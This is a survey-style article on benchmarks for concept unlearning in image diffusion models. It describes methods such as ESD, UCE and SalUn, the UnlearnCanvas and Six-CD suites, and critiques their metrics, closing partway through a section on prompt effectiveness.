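# Benchmark suites for evaluating unlearning in diffusion models

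## What concept unlearning is and what a benchmark for it must fix

Concept unlearning changes a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style, an object, a person, a cartoon character, or a type of unsafe image like nudity. It is also called concept erasure or concept removal. Most of the work is on text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture, and especially on Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights anyone can download. The model before the change is the base model, and the result is the unlearned model. To compare unlearning methods, researchers have published benchmark suites, which contain concepts, prompts, automatic judges and scores, usually with code.

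### From prompt to image

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes Stable Diffusion in three parts. A text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network called the U-Net works on the latent, a small compressed version of the image. A decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

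Generation starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, the program subtracts a little of that prediction, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times, until a clean latent remains. The prompt enters through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, where each patch of the image supplies a query Q and each word of the prompt supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, so each patch draws most on the words whose keys match its query.

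A further step, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the U-Net makes one prediction ε(z, c) with the prompt c and one prediction ε(z) without it, and the program extrapolates from the second towards the first:

ε̃ = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], with α > 1

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image. Several unlearning methods reverse that direction for the unwanted concept.

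### Why not retrain

Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web, including pictures that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. One remedy is to clean the data and train again, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. This took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 risky prompts, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Requests to remove a concept also keep arriving after training ends. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that every creator should be able to opt out at any time, which would mean a new training run for each request. Filtering the finished images takes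 little compute, but users who have the code can switch the filter off.

*Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the older, general field as removing the influence of specified training records, with a model retrained without those records as the standard of success. Concept unlearning instead targets a concept such as "nudity", which has no such list of records. The concept may come from a large and unknown part of the data, so retraining a model without it for comparison is impractical. Evaluators therefore have to judge an unlearned model mostly by its images, and their conclusion depends heavily on which images they ask for and how they score them.

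### Three families of methods

Fine-tuning methods train some of the model's weights further.

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains the U-Net so that its prediction for the concept's name points away from the concept, with a strength setting η. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and ESD-u changes the others.
- CA (Concept Ablation), the method of Kumari and colleagues, trains the model to treat the target as a broader "anchor" concept, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat yields an ordinary cat.
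- FMN (Forget-Me-Not), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, weakens the attention between image patches and the concept's words, in as little as 30 seconds.
- SalUn updates only the weights that matter most for the concept.
- SPM adds a very small adapter, which users can carry over to other diffusion models.
- AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, meaning prompts built to bring the concept back.

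Closed-form methods directly calculate a new weight matrix W that minimises ‖W·c_old − W₀·c_new‖², where W₀ is the original cross-attention matrix, c_old is the vector for the unwanted concept and c_new is the vector for its replacement. If "artist" replaces "Van Gogh", the edited layer handles "Van Gogh" roughly as the original handled "artist".

- UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), adds a list of concepts to preserve to this calculation.
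- MACE trains a small add-on module for each concept and then merges the modules by a closed-form step, as *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) explains, so that it can remove many concepts together.

Intervention at generation time leaves the weights alone.

- SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) makes a third noise prediction at each step, for a text description of unsafe content, and steers the image away from it.
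- SEGA (Semantic Guidance) applies similar steering to any concept that a user can describe in words.

The weakness of these methods is that anyone running the model locally can delete the extra step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes them as external to the model.

### Removal, retention and how to score them

Removal measures how rarely the target concept appears in the unlearned model's images, and retention measures how well the model still produces everything else. Improving one tends to worsen the other, especially for related concepts, which are similar to the target in appearance or meaning. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) gives the example that removing nudity lowers the quality of images of "woman" or "person".

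The most direct way to measure unlearning is with a detector, an automatic classifier that decides whether an image contains a given concept. Removal is the share of images generated from prompts for the target concept in which the detector does not find it. Retention is the share of images generated from other prompts in which the detector finds the requested concept. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes, one per model, and classified 500 images of each class. On average, the classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

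CLIP score needs no list of classes. CLIP turns the image and a text into vectors I and T, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, I·T ÷ (‖I‖‖T‖). A low score against the target's name suggests removal, and a high score against the prompt for some other concept suggests retention. However, the score can miss damage to other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, the CLIP score on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, fell only from 0.1592 to 0.1585 at strength η = 1 and 0.1586 at η = 3. The same two models lost 7% and 14% of their accuracy on ordinary objects.

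FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a vector. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the two sets,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

and lower is better. A good FID does not prove that a model kept its abilities. ESD-u at η = 1 scored 13.68 on COCO, better than the 14.50 of untouched Stable Diffusion, and its makers suggest that COCO's lack of nudity may be the reason. Nor does a worse FID always trouble viewers. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, saw FID rise from 14.43 to 18.76 under SLD's strongest setting, yet in their user study about 64% of judgements rated its images as good as the originals or better.

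### Testing before the suites

The same paper introduced Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which became the default test for unsafe content. Schramowski and colleagues took 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected up to 250 prompts for each from Lexica, a public archive of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Only 1.5% of them contain toxic language, so a word filter would catch few of them. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if it was flagged by either Q16, which covers a wide range of offensive content, or NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. The detectors flagged 39% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A given prompt may not produce unsafe content at all, a weakness that the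 later suite Six-CD was designed to correct.

I2P covers neither styles nor ordinary objects, so each team chose its own test for those. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) surveyed ten earlier papers before building their own suite. The table gives their counts by method; SA, SEOT, EDiff and SHS are other unlearning methods of the same period.

| Method | Object targets | Style targets | Retention measured after object removal |
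|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11 | 5 | yes |
| CA | 4 | 4 | no |
| FMN | 7 | 1 | no |
| UCE | 11 | 7 | no |
| SA | 31 | 1 | no |
| SalUn | 11 | 0 | yes |
| SPM | 24 | 5 | yes |
| SEOT | 22 | 2 | yes |
| EDiff | 2 | 0 | yes |
| SHS | 1 | 0 | no |

For styles, the survey is somewhat harsh in crediting only the UCE paper with a quantitative measure of removal and none of the ten papers with a measure of retention. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 people rate how much of the erased styles and of other artists' styles remained, and Kumari and colleagues plotted scores for the concepts surrounding four erased styles. The survey's broader complaint still holds, because no two of these papers ran the same test.

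Two papers could report different scores for the same method even when they used the same metric. The SLD paper gives FIDs of 16.90 and 18.76 for its medium and maximum settings, but Gandikota and colleagues got 18.71 and 25.29 when they ran SLD themselves. They printed the published figures in their table and put their own in a footnote. In September 2026, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues still complained in *eval-unlearn* that researchers test methods on different data, with different metrics and settings.

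### The choices a suite fixes

A suite settles six things in advance, and any of them can change which method comes out ahead.

A benchmark must first fix the base model, because the measured reduction depends on it. After ESD, 134 of the images from the 4,703 I2P prompts still showed exposed body parts. That is a cut of 83% from the 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it would be a cut of only 68% from the 417 for version 2.0. Kumar and colleagues note that most evaluations of fine-tuning methods use models built on a U-Net, and that the training objectives often depend on that design. They had to adapt the UnlearnCanvas test to newer generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity). UnlearnCanvas uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 and eval-unlearn uses v1.4, both from 2022, so good results on either don't show that a method works on newer designs.

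A benchmark must also fix its target concepts, because the same method can score very differently on different targets. In the ESD experiment, accuracy on "French horn" fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, while accuracy on "church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings. ESD would therefore look near-perfect on a suite of targets like "French horn" and barely effective on a suite of targets like "church". Erasing "French horn" also did more damage to the other classes, whose accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 49.4%. Accuracy on "cassette player" fell to 0.6%, but the classifier had recognised it in only 15.6% of the base model's images, so there was little to remove.

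Prompts can favour one kind of edit over another. ESD-x changes the layers that process the prompt, so it works best when the prompt names the concept, as in "art in the style of Van Gogh". Many I2P prompts never mention nudity, and ESD-u does better on those. Prompts that an attacker has optimised are harder still. Suites that use them report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that bring the concept back.

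The detectors' false positives limit how low a method can score. Q16 and NudeNet still flagged 9% of images under SLD's strongest setting, and Schramowski and colleagues put the detectors' false positive rate at about the same level. Below that level, the test can hardly distinguish a good method from a perfect one. Scores also depend on what counts as a violation. Schramowski and colleagues accepted provocative images and had NudeNet flag only exposed genitalia, while Gandikota and colleagues counted several other kinds of nudity.

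A method's settings alone may decide its ranking. SLD comes in four strengths, which left 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% of I2P images inappropriate, from weakest to strongest. Giving Stable Diffusion the unsafe concepts as a "negative prompt", which users could already do, left 18%. SLD therefore does worse than a negative prompt at its weak setting, about the same at medium, and better at the two strongest. A suite that runs every method at its default settings tests those settings as well as the method.

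Last is the way a suite combines its scores. Gandikota and colleagues tried three strengths of ESD-u on nudity:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

If a suite defines retention as 100 minus the loss and averages it with removal, the three models score 88, 87 and 79, and the gentlest setting, η = 1, ranks first. If removal counts double, the scores become 86.3, 87.3 and 83.3, and the middle setting ranks first. If only removal counts, η = 10 ranks first, although it did about five times as much damage to ordinary objects as η = 1.

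## UnlearnCanvas: sixty styles crossed with twenty objects

Zhang and colleagues built UnlearnCanvas to replace one-off tests with a small, fixed set of styles and objects. It contains pictures that each combine one style with one object, a diffusion model that can draw every combination, and classifiers that recognise the styles and objects in its output almost without error. An evaluator can remove any one style or object and then check whether the model can still draw the rest. The suite appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in October 2026.

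### Building the suite

Zhang and colleagues collected 20 photographs from Pexels, a free stock photo site, for each of 20 object classes, including dogs, butterflies, sandwiches, towers, flames and the sea. They converted each of the 400 photographs into 60 styles using presets in Fotor, a commercial photo editor. Some presets are named after an artist or movement (Van Gogh, Monet, Cubism, Ukiyoe), and others have names like Magic Cube, Meteor Shower and Warm Love. With the originals, this makes about 24,400 images, the count in *GUDA* (2026), a study of how training images influence a model. Every image has a caption of the form "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style".

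Each photograph appears in all 60 styles, so every style contains the same 400 scenes. A classifier that can tell two styles apart must therefore be using style, not subject.

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the whole dataset for 20,000 steps and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. They also trained two classifiers, one for styles and one for objects, on 90% of the images. Both are ViT-Large models, neural networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The team then generated five images of every style-object pair with each saved copy and kept the copy whose images the classifiers recognised best. The benchmark also uses these classifiers for scoring, so selecting the base model this way makes its starting scores look as good as possible.

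The experiments use only 50 of the 60 styles because Zhang and colleagues set ten aside for later work. Those 50 styles and the 20 objects make 70 targets, and each method has to remove each target separately. The experiments took around 60,000 GPU-hours in total, which may explain why later papers often run only part of the suite. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), for example, tests ten styles.

### Why not WikiArt

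WikiArt labels its large collection of real artworks by style but not by object, so an evaluator using it could not tell whether removing a style had damaged the model's ability to draw a horse.

WikiArt is also a poor basis for training a classifier to judge generated images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ViT-Large classifier on WikiArt, and it reached 85.4% accuracy on unseen real artworks. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on WikiArt and generated paintings in each artist's style. The classifier matched only 56.7% of the images from version 2.0 to the right artist, and 41.2% of those from version 1.5. On the UnlearnCanvas styles, the same kind of classifier scored 99.9% on unseen pictures and 98.8% on pictures from the fine-tuned version 1.5. Comparing results for version 1.5 alone gives 41.2% against 98.8%, a wider gap than the 56.7% against 98% in the paper's main text.

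An inaccurate classifier would make a removal test unreliable. If the classifier recognises a style in only 56.7% of a model's images before unlearning, the other 43.3% would already count as successful removal.

The suite gets this precision by defining style narrowly. Fotor's Van Gogh style is a single filter, whereas Van Gogh's real paintings vary a good deal. A good score shows that a method can remove the look of that filter, but it doesn't establish that the method would remove a living artist's style from a model trained on that artist's own work.

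### UA, IRA and CRA, with one target worked through

The suite's main scores all come from the two classifiers. Unlearning accuracy (UA) measures removal as the share of images generated from prompts for the target that the classifier assigns to another class. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images generated from prompts for other concepts in the target's domain that the classifier labels correctly. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the equivalent share for the other domain, so after a style is removed, it measures whether the model can still generate objects.

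To test unlearning of the Van Gogh style, for example, the evaluator applies a method to the base model and then generates images for every style-object pair. *SPARE* (2026), which introduces a newer method, specifies five images per pair, each from a different seed, for a total of 5,000 images across 50 styles and 20 objects.

- 100 of the images come from Van Gogh prompts (20 objects, five seeds). If the style classifier labels one of them Van Gogh, UA is 99%.
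- The other 49 styles account for 4,900 images. If the style classifier finds the requested style in 3,969 of them, IRA is 81%.
- If the object classifier finds the requested object in 4,606 of those 4,900 images, CRA is 94%.

These invented counts match ESD's average results on styles. When the target is an object, such as dogs, UA and IRA come from the object classifier instead, and CRA comes from the style classifier.

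The definition of UA is worth checking when comparing papers. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses it, defining UA as the share of images that the classifier assigns to the unwanted concept, but the scores in its table follow the original definition.

### Nine methods compared

Zhang and colleagues ran nine of the ten methods from their survey and left out SA because it needed too much computing time. Among the nine, SEOT suppresses the part of the prompt that names the target. EDiff retrains the model to give neutral output for the target. SHS (Scissorhands) resets some of the model's weights and then repairs the damage with further training.

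The accuracy columns below are percentages, and higher is better. Lower is better for FID and the three resource-use columns. Accuracy and FID are rounded to one decimal place.

| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | FID | Time (s) | Memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 6,163 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
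| FMN | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 131.4 | 350 | 17.9 | 4.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 | 434 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 | 734 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 | 667 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 62.4 | 95 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 59.8 | 29,700 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
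| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 1,567 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| SHS | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 | 119.3 | 1,223 | 31.2 | 4.0 |

ESD and UCE remove styles almost equally well, at 98.58% and 98.40%, but UCE does much more damage to the model's other abilities. After ESD, the model still draws the other styles correctly in 80.97% of images and the requested object in 93.96%. After UCE, those figures are 60.22% and 47.71%, and UCE's FID of 182.01 is the worst in the table. A paper that reported only removal would have missed this difference. UCE is faster, taking about seven minutes per target compared with an hour and 43 minutes for ESD.

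A method's results on styles are also a poor guide to its results on objects. ESD is strong on styles, but after it removes one object, its accuracy on the remaining objects is only 55.78%. FMN's UA drops from 88.48% on styles to 45.64% on objects. SalUn is the only method above 86% in all six accuracy columns, but it needs 30.8 GB of GPU memory, six times as much as UCE. CA has the best FID, but its target is still recognisable in more than half of the images after object removal. SPM takes over eight hours per target.

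Results vary widely between targets, which the averages don't show. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports per-object results for a reinforcement learning method. UA varies only from 90.19% (jellyfish) to 98.71% (horses), while IRA ranges from 64.76% (fishes) to 96.42% (rabbits), so the damage depends far more on the choice of target than the removal does.

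Zhang and colleagues also tuned the nine methods unequally. They searched systematically for good settings for FMN and SalUn, adjusted the learning rate and training length of EDiff and SHS, and ran ESD, SPM and SEOT largely with their recommended settings. UCE needs a replacement for each target, and the team used the next name in the alphabet, so Van Gogh became Vibrant Flow and dogs became fishes. A more generic substitute, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh", might have done less harm to the rest of the model.

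### Is the other domain harder to keep?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this table that CRA is harder to preserve than IRA, and they repeat this on the project's website. If true, the finding would be important because earlier tests had hardly looked for damage outside the target's own domain.

For object removal, the table supports the paper's claim that cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is lower than in-domain retain accuracy (IRA). CRA is lower for all nine methods except SalUn, and the average gap is 13 points. For style removal, CRA is lower for only six of the nine, and the average gap shrinks to 4 points. The other three, ESD, SalUn and EDiff, keep objects better than they keep the remaining styles, EDiff by 25 points. The paper names five other methods that behave like UCE but does not discuss these three.

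Newer methods weaken the claim further, even for objects. After object removal, MiM-MU, which Cheng and colleagues propose, has a CRA of 96.65% and an IRA of 91.41%. HGSS, from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), has 95.58% and 94.63%. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 97.97% and 91.92% for SAEmnesia with an add-on called PER, though without PER its CRA is lower than its IRA. The ordering in the 2024 table probably reflects how those nine methods work more than it reflects unlearning in general.

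### Attacked prompts, pairs and sequences

Zhang and colleagues also ran three tests that resemble what an unlearned model might face in use. In the first, they attacked the models with UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds five optimised word fragments to the start of the prompt. Under attack, every method's UA was below 60%, and UCE's fell from above 90% to below 50%. The 60% figure is less informative for CA, SEOT and SPM, whose UA on styles was only 57% to 61% before the attack.

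In the second test, the method should unlearn a style-object pair, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, but still be able to generate Van Gogh cats and Picasso dogs. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 of the 1,200 possible pairs and measured retention by style consistency (other objects in the target's style), object consistency (the target's object in other styles) and accuracy on unrelated prompts. The table gives percentages rounded to one decimal place.

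| Method | UA | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| FMN | 45.4 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| CA | 47.9 | 10.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| SEOT | 29.3 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 85.5 |
| SPM | 45.7 | 41.3 | 36.3 | 67.8 |
| EDiff | 71.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 |
| SHS | 55.3 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 84.0 |

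ESD removes the target style-object pair in 91.42% of images, but it also damages the model's ability to generate related concepts. The model succeeds in 4.88% of images when prompted for another object in the target style, and in 14.72% when prompted for the target object in another style. It succeeds in 84.38% of images on unrelated prompts, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed the damage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ESD fails here because it learns from a single prompt, which cannot define the target's scope.

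For style-object pairs, Zhang and colleagues count an image as a UA success only if the classifiers find neither the target's object nor its style. If a method answered "dogs in Van Gogh style" with an ordinary photograph of a dog, the image would count as a failure even though the method had removed the pair as requested. This definition favours methods like ESD that remove more than the pair, and SalUn's 42.21% may be low partly because it leaves the object or the style in place. Zhang and colleagues also say that UA is more than 20 points lower for pairs than for single concepts. Compared with the mean of each method's style and object UA, the drop is that large for five of the nine methods, while ESD's is only four points.

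The third test removes six styles one after another, as a company would have to do if requests kept arriving. After each removal, the team measured UA for all the styles removed so far and the average of IRA and CRA on the concepts that were never targeted. The test covers eight methods because SEOT, in its original form, cannot handle successive removals.

As methods removed more styles, ones they had already removed came back. ESD's unlearning accuracy (UA) on the first style it removed fell from 100% to 75% after five more removals, and SalUn's fell from 84% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues call this a rebound and take it as a sign that the model had retained the knowledge.

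Retention also fell, sometimes sharply after a single removal. UCE's retention dropped from 81.42% after the first removal to 29.38% after the second, and EDiff's from 89.37% after the second to 14.35% after the third. ESD's declined more gradually, from 77.46% to 12.95% over six removals. CA and SalUn ended highest, at around 60%, but they removed the styles less thoroughly.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with MiM-MU, which retrains the model to treat a prompt for the target as an empty prompt. Unlike SalUn, it does not rehearse the concepts the model should keep. Over the six requests, UA on the first style stayed between 98% and 100%, but retention fell by about a quarter, from 90.90% to 67.47%, even though MiM-MU was designed with this problem in mind. Removing the six styles together changed the result for SalUn, whose UA was only 10.83%, compared with 98.33% for MiM-MU. Results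 for a single removal evidently do not carry over to several, whether the removals are sequential or simultaneous.

### What a forced choice conceals

Both classifiers must assign every image to one of their classes, so even a ruined image gets a label. That label is nearly always something other than the target, and the suite then counts the image as a successful removal.

If a method damaged the model so badly that it produced only noise, and the classifier's guesses were spread evenly across the 60 styles, the classifier would pick the target style one time in 60. UA would then be about 98%, the same as ESD and UCE score on styles. For objects, with 20 classes, it would be 95%.

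Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD had removed an object, the classifier labeled most of the images "Sea" or "Trees". The images contained no clear object, only textures that resembled waves and foliage. SalUn's images were spread across 11 classes and usually still had the outline of some object, because SalUn trains the model to substitute a random concept for the target. Both kinds of output raise UA, though a user would find SalUn's much more usable. ESD's UA is unusually low when the target is "Sea" because the images still look like waves, so the classifier labels them "Sea" and they count as failures to unlearn.

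IRA and CRA catch a model that fails at everything. After six removals, UCE's UA was between 95% and 99% for all six styles, but its retention was only 11.31%, so those UA scores mean almost nothing. IRA and CRA offer less protection when the damage is confined to prompts for the target. A model without the Monet style should answer "dogs in Monet style" with a dog in some other style. Cheng and colleagues found that SalUn sometimes left out the object for such prompts, and UA does not penalise that.

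*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tried a stricter standard. Its "retain-only" reference model is Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas without the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh images. Training such a model is usually impractical, but here the styles come from a small dataset, so leaving some out takes little compute.

They then measured how far each unlearned model was from the retain-only model, using a score they call FADE:

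FADE = E over x from the retain-only model of log [p_retain(x | c) ÷ p_unlearned(x | c)] + E over x from the unlearned model of log [p_unlearned(x | c) ÷ p_retain(x | c)]

Here c is the prompt and p(x | c) is the probability a model assigns to image x for that prompt. The first term is large when the retain-only model's images are improbable under the unlearned model, and the second is large when the unlearned model's images are improbable under the retain-only model. Diffusion models do not provide these probabilities directly, so Cho and colleagues estimated them from how accurately each model predicts the noise in a noisy copy of the image. A score near zero means the two models behave alike. They obtained the following scores for Van Gogh.

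| Model | UA | Accuracy on other styles | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Retain-only, different training seed | 99% | 93% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

All four methods, including ESD with its perfect UA, left the model further from the retain-only model than it was before unlearning. The reason is visible in the images. When asked for a Van Gogh, retain-only models produced a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, whatever the training seed. ESD and EDiff produced pictures with no particular style. Cho and colleagues point out that an outsider could use this difference to work out which artist was removed.

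How much this matters depends on the goal. A company that wants its model to stop imitating a painter may be satisfied with neutral pictures, and ESD was designed to steer away from a concept, not to match a model that was never trained on it. FADE is a better test of whether unlearning produced a match to such a model than of whether it stopped the output. The retain-only model also started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose original training data very likely included Van Gogh's paintings, and the blue and the waves may be a trace of them. It still scored 99% on UA because the suite's classifier has learned only Fotor's filter, so a model can pass without losing anything it learned about the painter.

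### Newly taught styles, one template, no error bars

Every method in the suite is tested on a model that learned these 60 styles through fine-tuning immediately before unlearning. Undoing recent training on one narrow set of pictures may be easier than removing a concept the model learned from thousands of scattered web images, or simply different. The suite doesn't test the removal of concepts learned from scattered web images.

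UnlearnCanvas's prompts are just as uniform. Training and testing share one template, which always names the concept. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a prompt like "a starry night with swirling brushstrokes" brings back the Van Gogh style without naming it. This favors ESD in particular, because Zhang and colleagues ran ESD-x, the variant that does best on prompts that name the concept.

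The results also have no error bars. Zhang and colleagues explain that they omitted them because they averaged over dozens of removals and found a variance below 1%. Sampling noise is indeed small at that scale. With 100 images per target, a UA of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, which falls to about 0.4 when averaged over 50 styles. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* averages over ten styles, which leaves a standard error of nearly one point, and its largest gain in UA is 4.10 points.

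Differences in training and settings can affect results far more than sampling noise does. Cho and colleagues ran SalUn with its default settings and got UAs of 74% for Monet, 89% for Picasso and 26% for Van Gogh, the suite's best-known style. Zhang and colleagues, who had tuned it, reported an average UA of 86.26%.

This uncertainty matters more now that the leading scores are close together. After object removal, the best method in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* has a UA of 94.02%, an IRA of 96.11% and a CRA of 95.87%. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* covers all 70 targets and reports an object UA of 94.27% for HGSS. That is 4.11 points higher than the version it builds on, but object IRA and CRA are three to four points lower. The style classifier recognises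 only 98.8% of the intact model's images, so these scores have little room to rise. FID can't be used to compare the methods, because the HGSS paper computes it against a different reference set from the one used for the older figures.

### Retention outside the dataset

IRA and CRA measure retention only on the suite's own styles and objects. Cheng and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores of methods that train on the concepts they should keep. SalUn, for instance, trains on images of the remaining classes while it removes the target. The suite then measures retention on those same classes, so SalUn's object CRA of 99.59% partly reflects how well that training worked.

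Unlearning can also affect images outside the benchmark's styles and objects. On 10,000 images generated from COCO captions, the fine-tuned base model had an FID of 37.31. After SalUn, FID rose to 49.74, and the images showed distortions and often didn't match the caption. After MiM-MU, it was 34.42. CLIP scores barely reflected the difference, at 0.2761 for SalUn and 0.2780 for both the base model and MiM-MU.

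The rise after SalUn is good evidence of damage that the suite's own scores miss. The improvement after MiM-MU is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on stylised pictures had already made the base model worse at ordinary photographs than the original Stable Diffusion v1.5, so a method that partly undid the fine-tuning would improve its COCO score. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a recovery of lost quality. Evaluators who use this test would do well to report the original model's score beside the fine-tuned model's.

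The suite's classes are also very different from one another. Dogs and cats are easy to separate, but a real request may be to remove one breed among many. Cheng and colleagues ran both methods on collections of dog breeds, flower species and bird species, removing one class and testing the neighbouring ones. With dogs, accuracy on the neighbouring breeds was 35.83% after SalUn and 37.50% after MiM-MU, even though SalUn had rehearsed those breeds. With birds, accuracy on the neighbouring species was 78.33% after SalUn but only 47.50% after MiM-MU, which had done better on COCO.

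## Six-CD: six kinds of unwanted concept

*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, CVPR 2025) tests ten unlearning methods on six categories of unwanted concept, including the real people, cartoon characters and unsafe images that UnlearnCanvas lacks. Its main experiments use the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, so every target is something the model learned from its web images, whereas UnlearnCanvas's base model learns the target styles shortly before each test. *Six-CD* also proposes a way to filter out prompts that rarely produce unsafe images, and a score for whether an unlearned model still draws the harmless part of a prompt.

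### The six categories and their judges

Ren and colleagues divide unwanted concepts into general and specific. Harm and nudity are general, because users can request them in many ways without using any particular word. Celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles are specific, because users request them by name.

| Category | Contents | Where they come from | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
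| Harm | 6,326 prompts, 991 after filtering | Four collections of unsafe prompts | Q16 |
| Nudity | 4,518 prompts, 1,539 after filtering | The same four collections | NudeNet |
| Celebrities | 94 people | CPDM, a dataset for copyright research | GIPHY Celebrity Detector |
| Copyrighted characters | 100 characters | CPDM and FiveThirtyEight's list of comic characters | A ResNet-50 classifier |
| Objects | 10 classes | ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs | A second ResNet-50 classifier |
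| Art styles | 10 styles | The MACE paper | CLIP score |

For the specific categories, Six-CD inserts each name into four prompt templates. It trains its own two classifiers, both ResNet-50s, a standard type of image-recognition network. It includes only celebrities whom Stable Diffusion can draw and the GIPHY detector can recognise, so the detector finds the right person in 94% of the base model's images. This gives the test a reliable baseline but limits it to very famous faces.

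The general prompts come from I2P, MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, the Unsafe Diffusion collection, and a large uncensored set of user prompts. The last three label prompts only as safe or unsafe, so the team generated images from the prompts to sort them. If NudeNet detected exposed genitals, breasts, buttocks or anus, the prompt went under nudity. Q16 then checked the rest, and those it flagged went under harm. A prompt for a scene that is both violent and nude goes under nudity. Only NudeNet scores the result, so any violence that remains after unlearning isn't counted.

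### Prompt effectiveness

The effectiveness of a prompt is the fraction of images that contain the unwanted concept when the base model generates from that prompt with different seeds. Ren and colleagues used five seeds, so effectiveness ranges from 0/5 to 5/5. Most I2P prompts score low, especially those for nudity.

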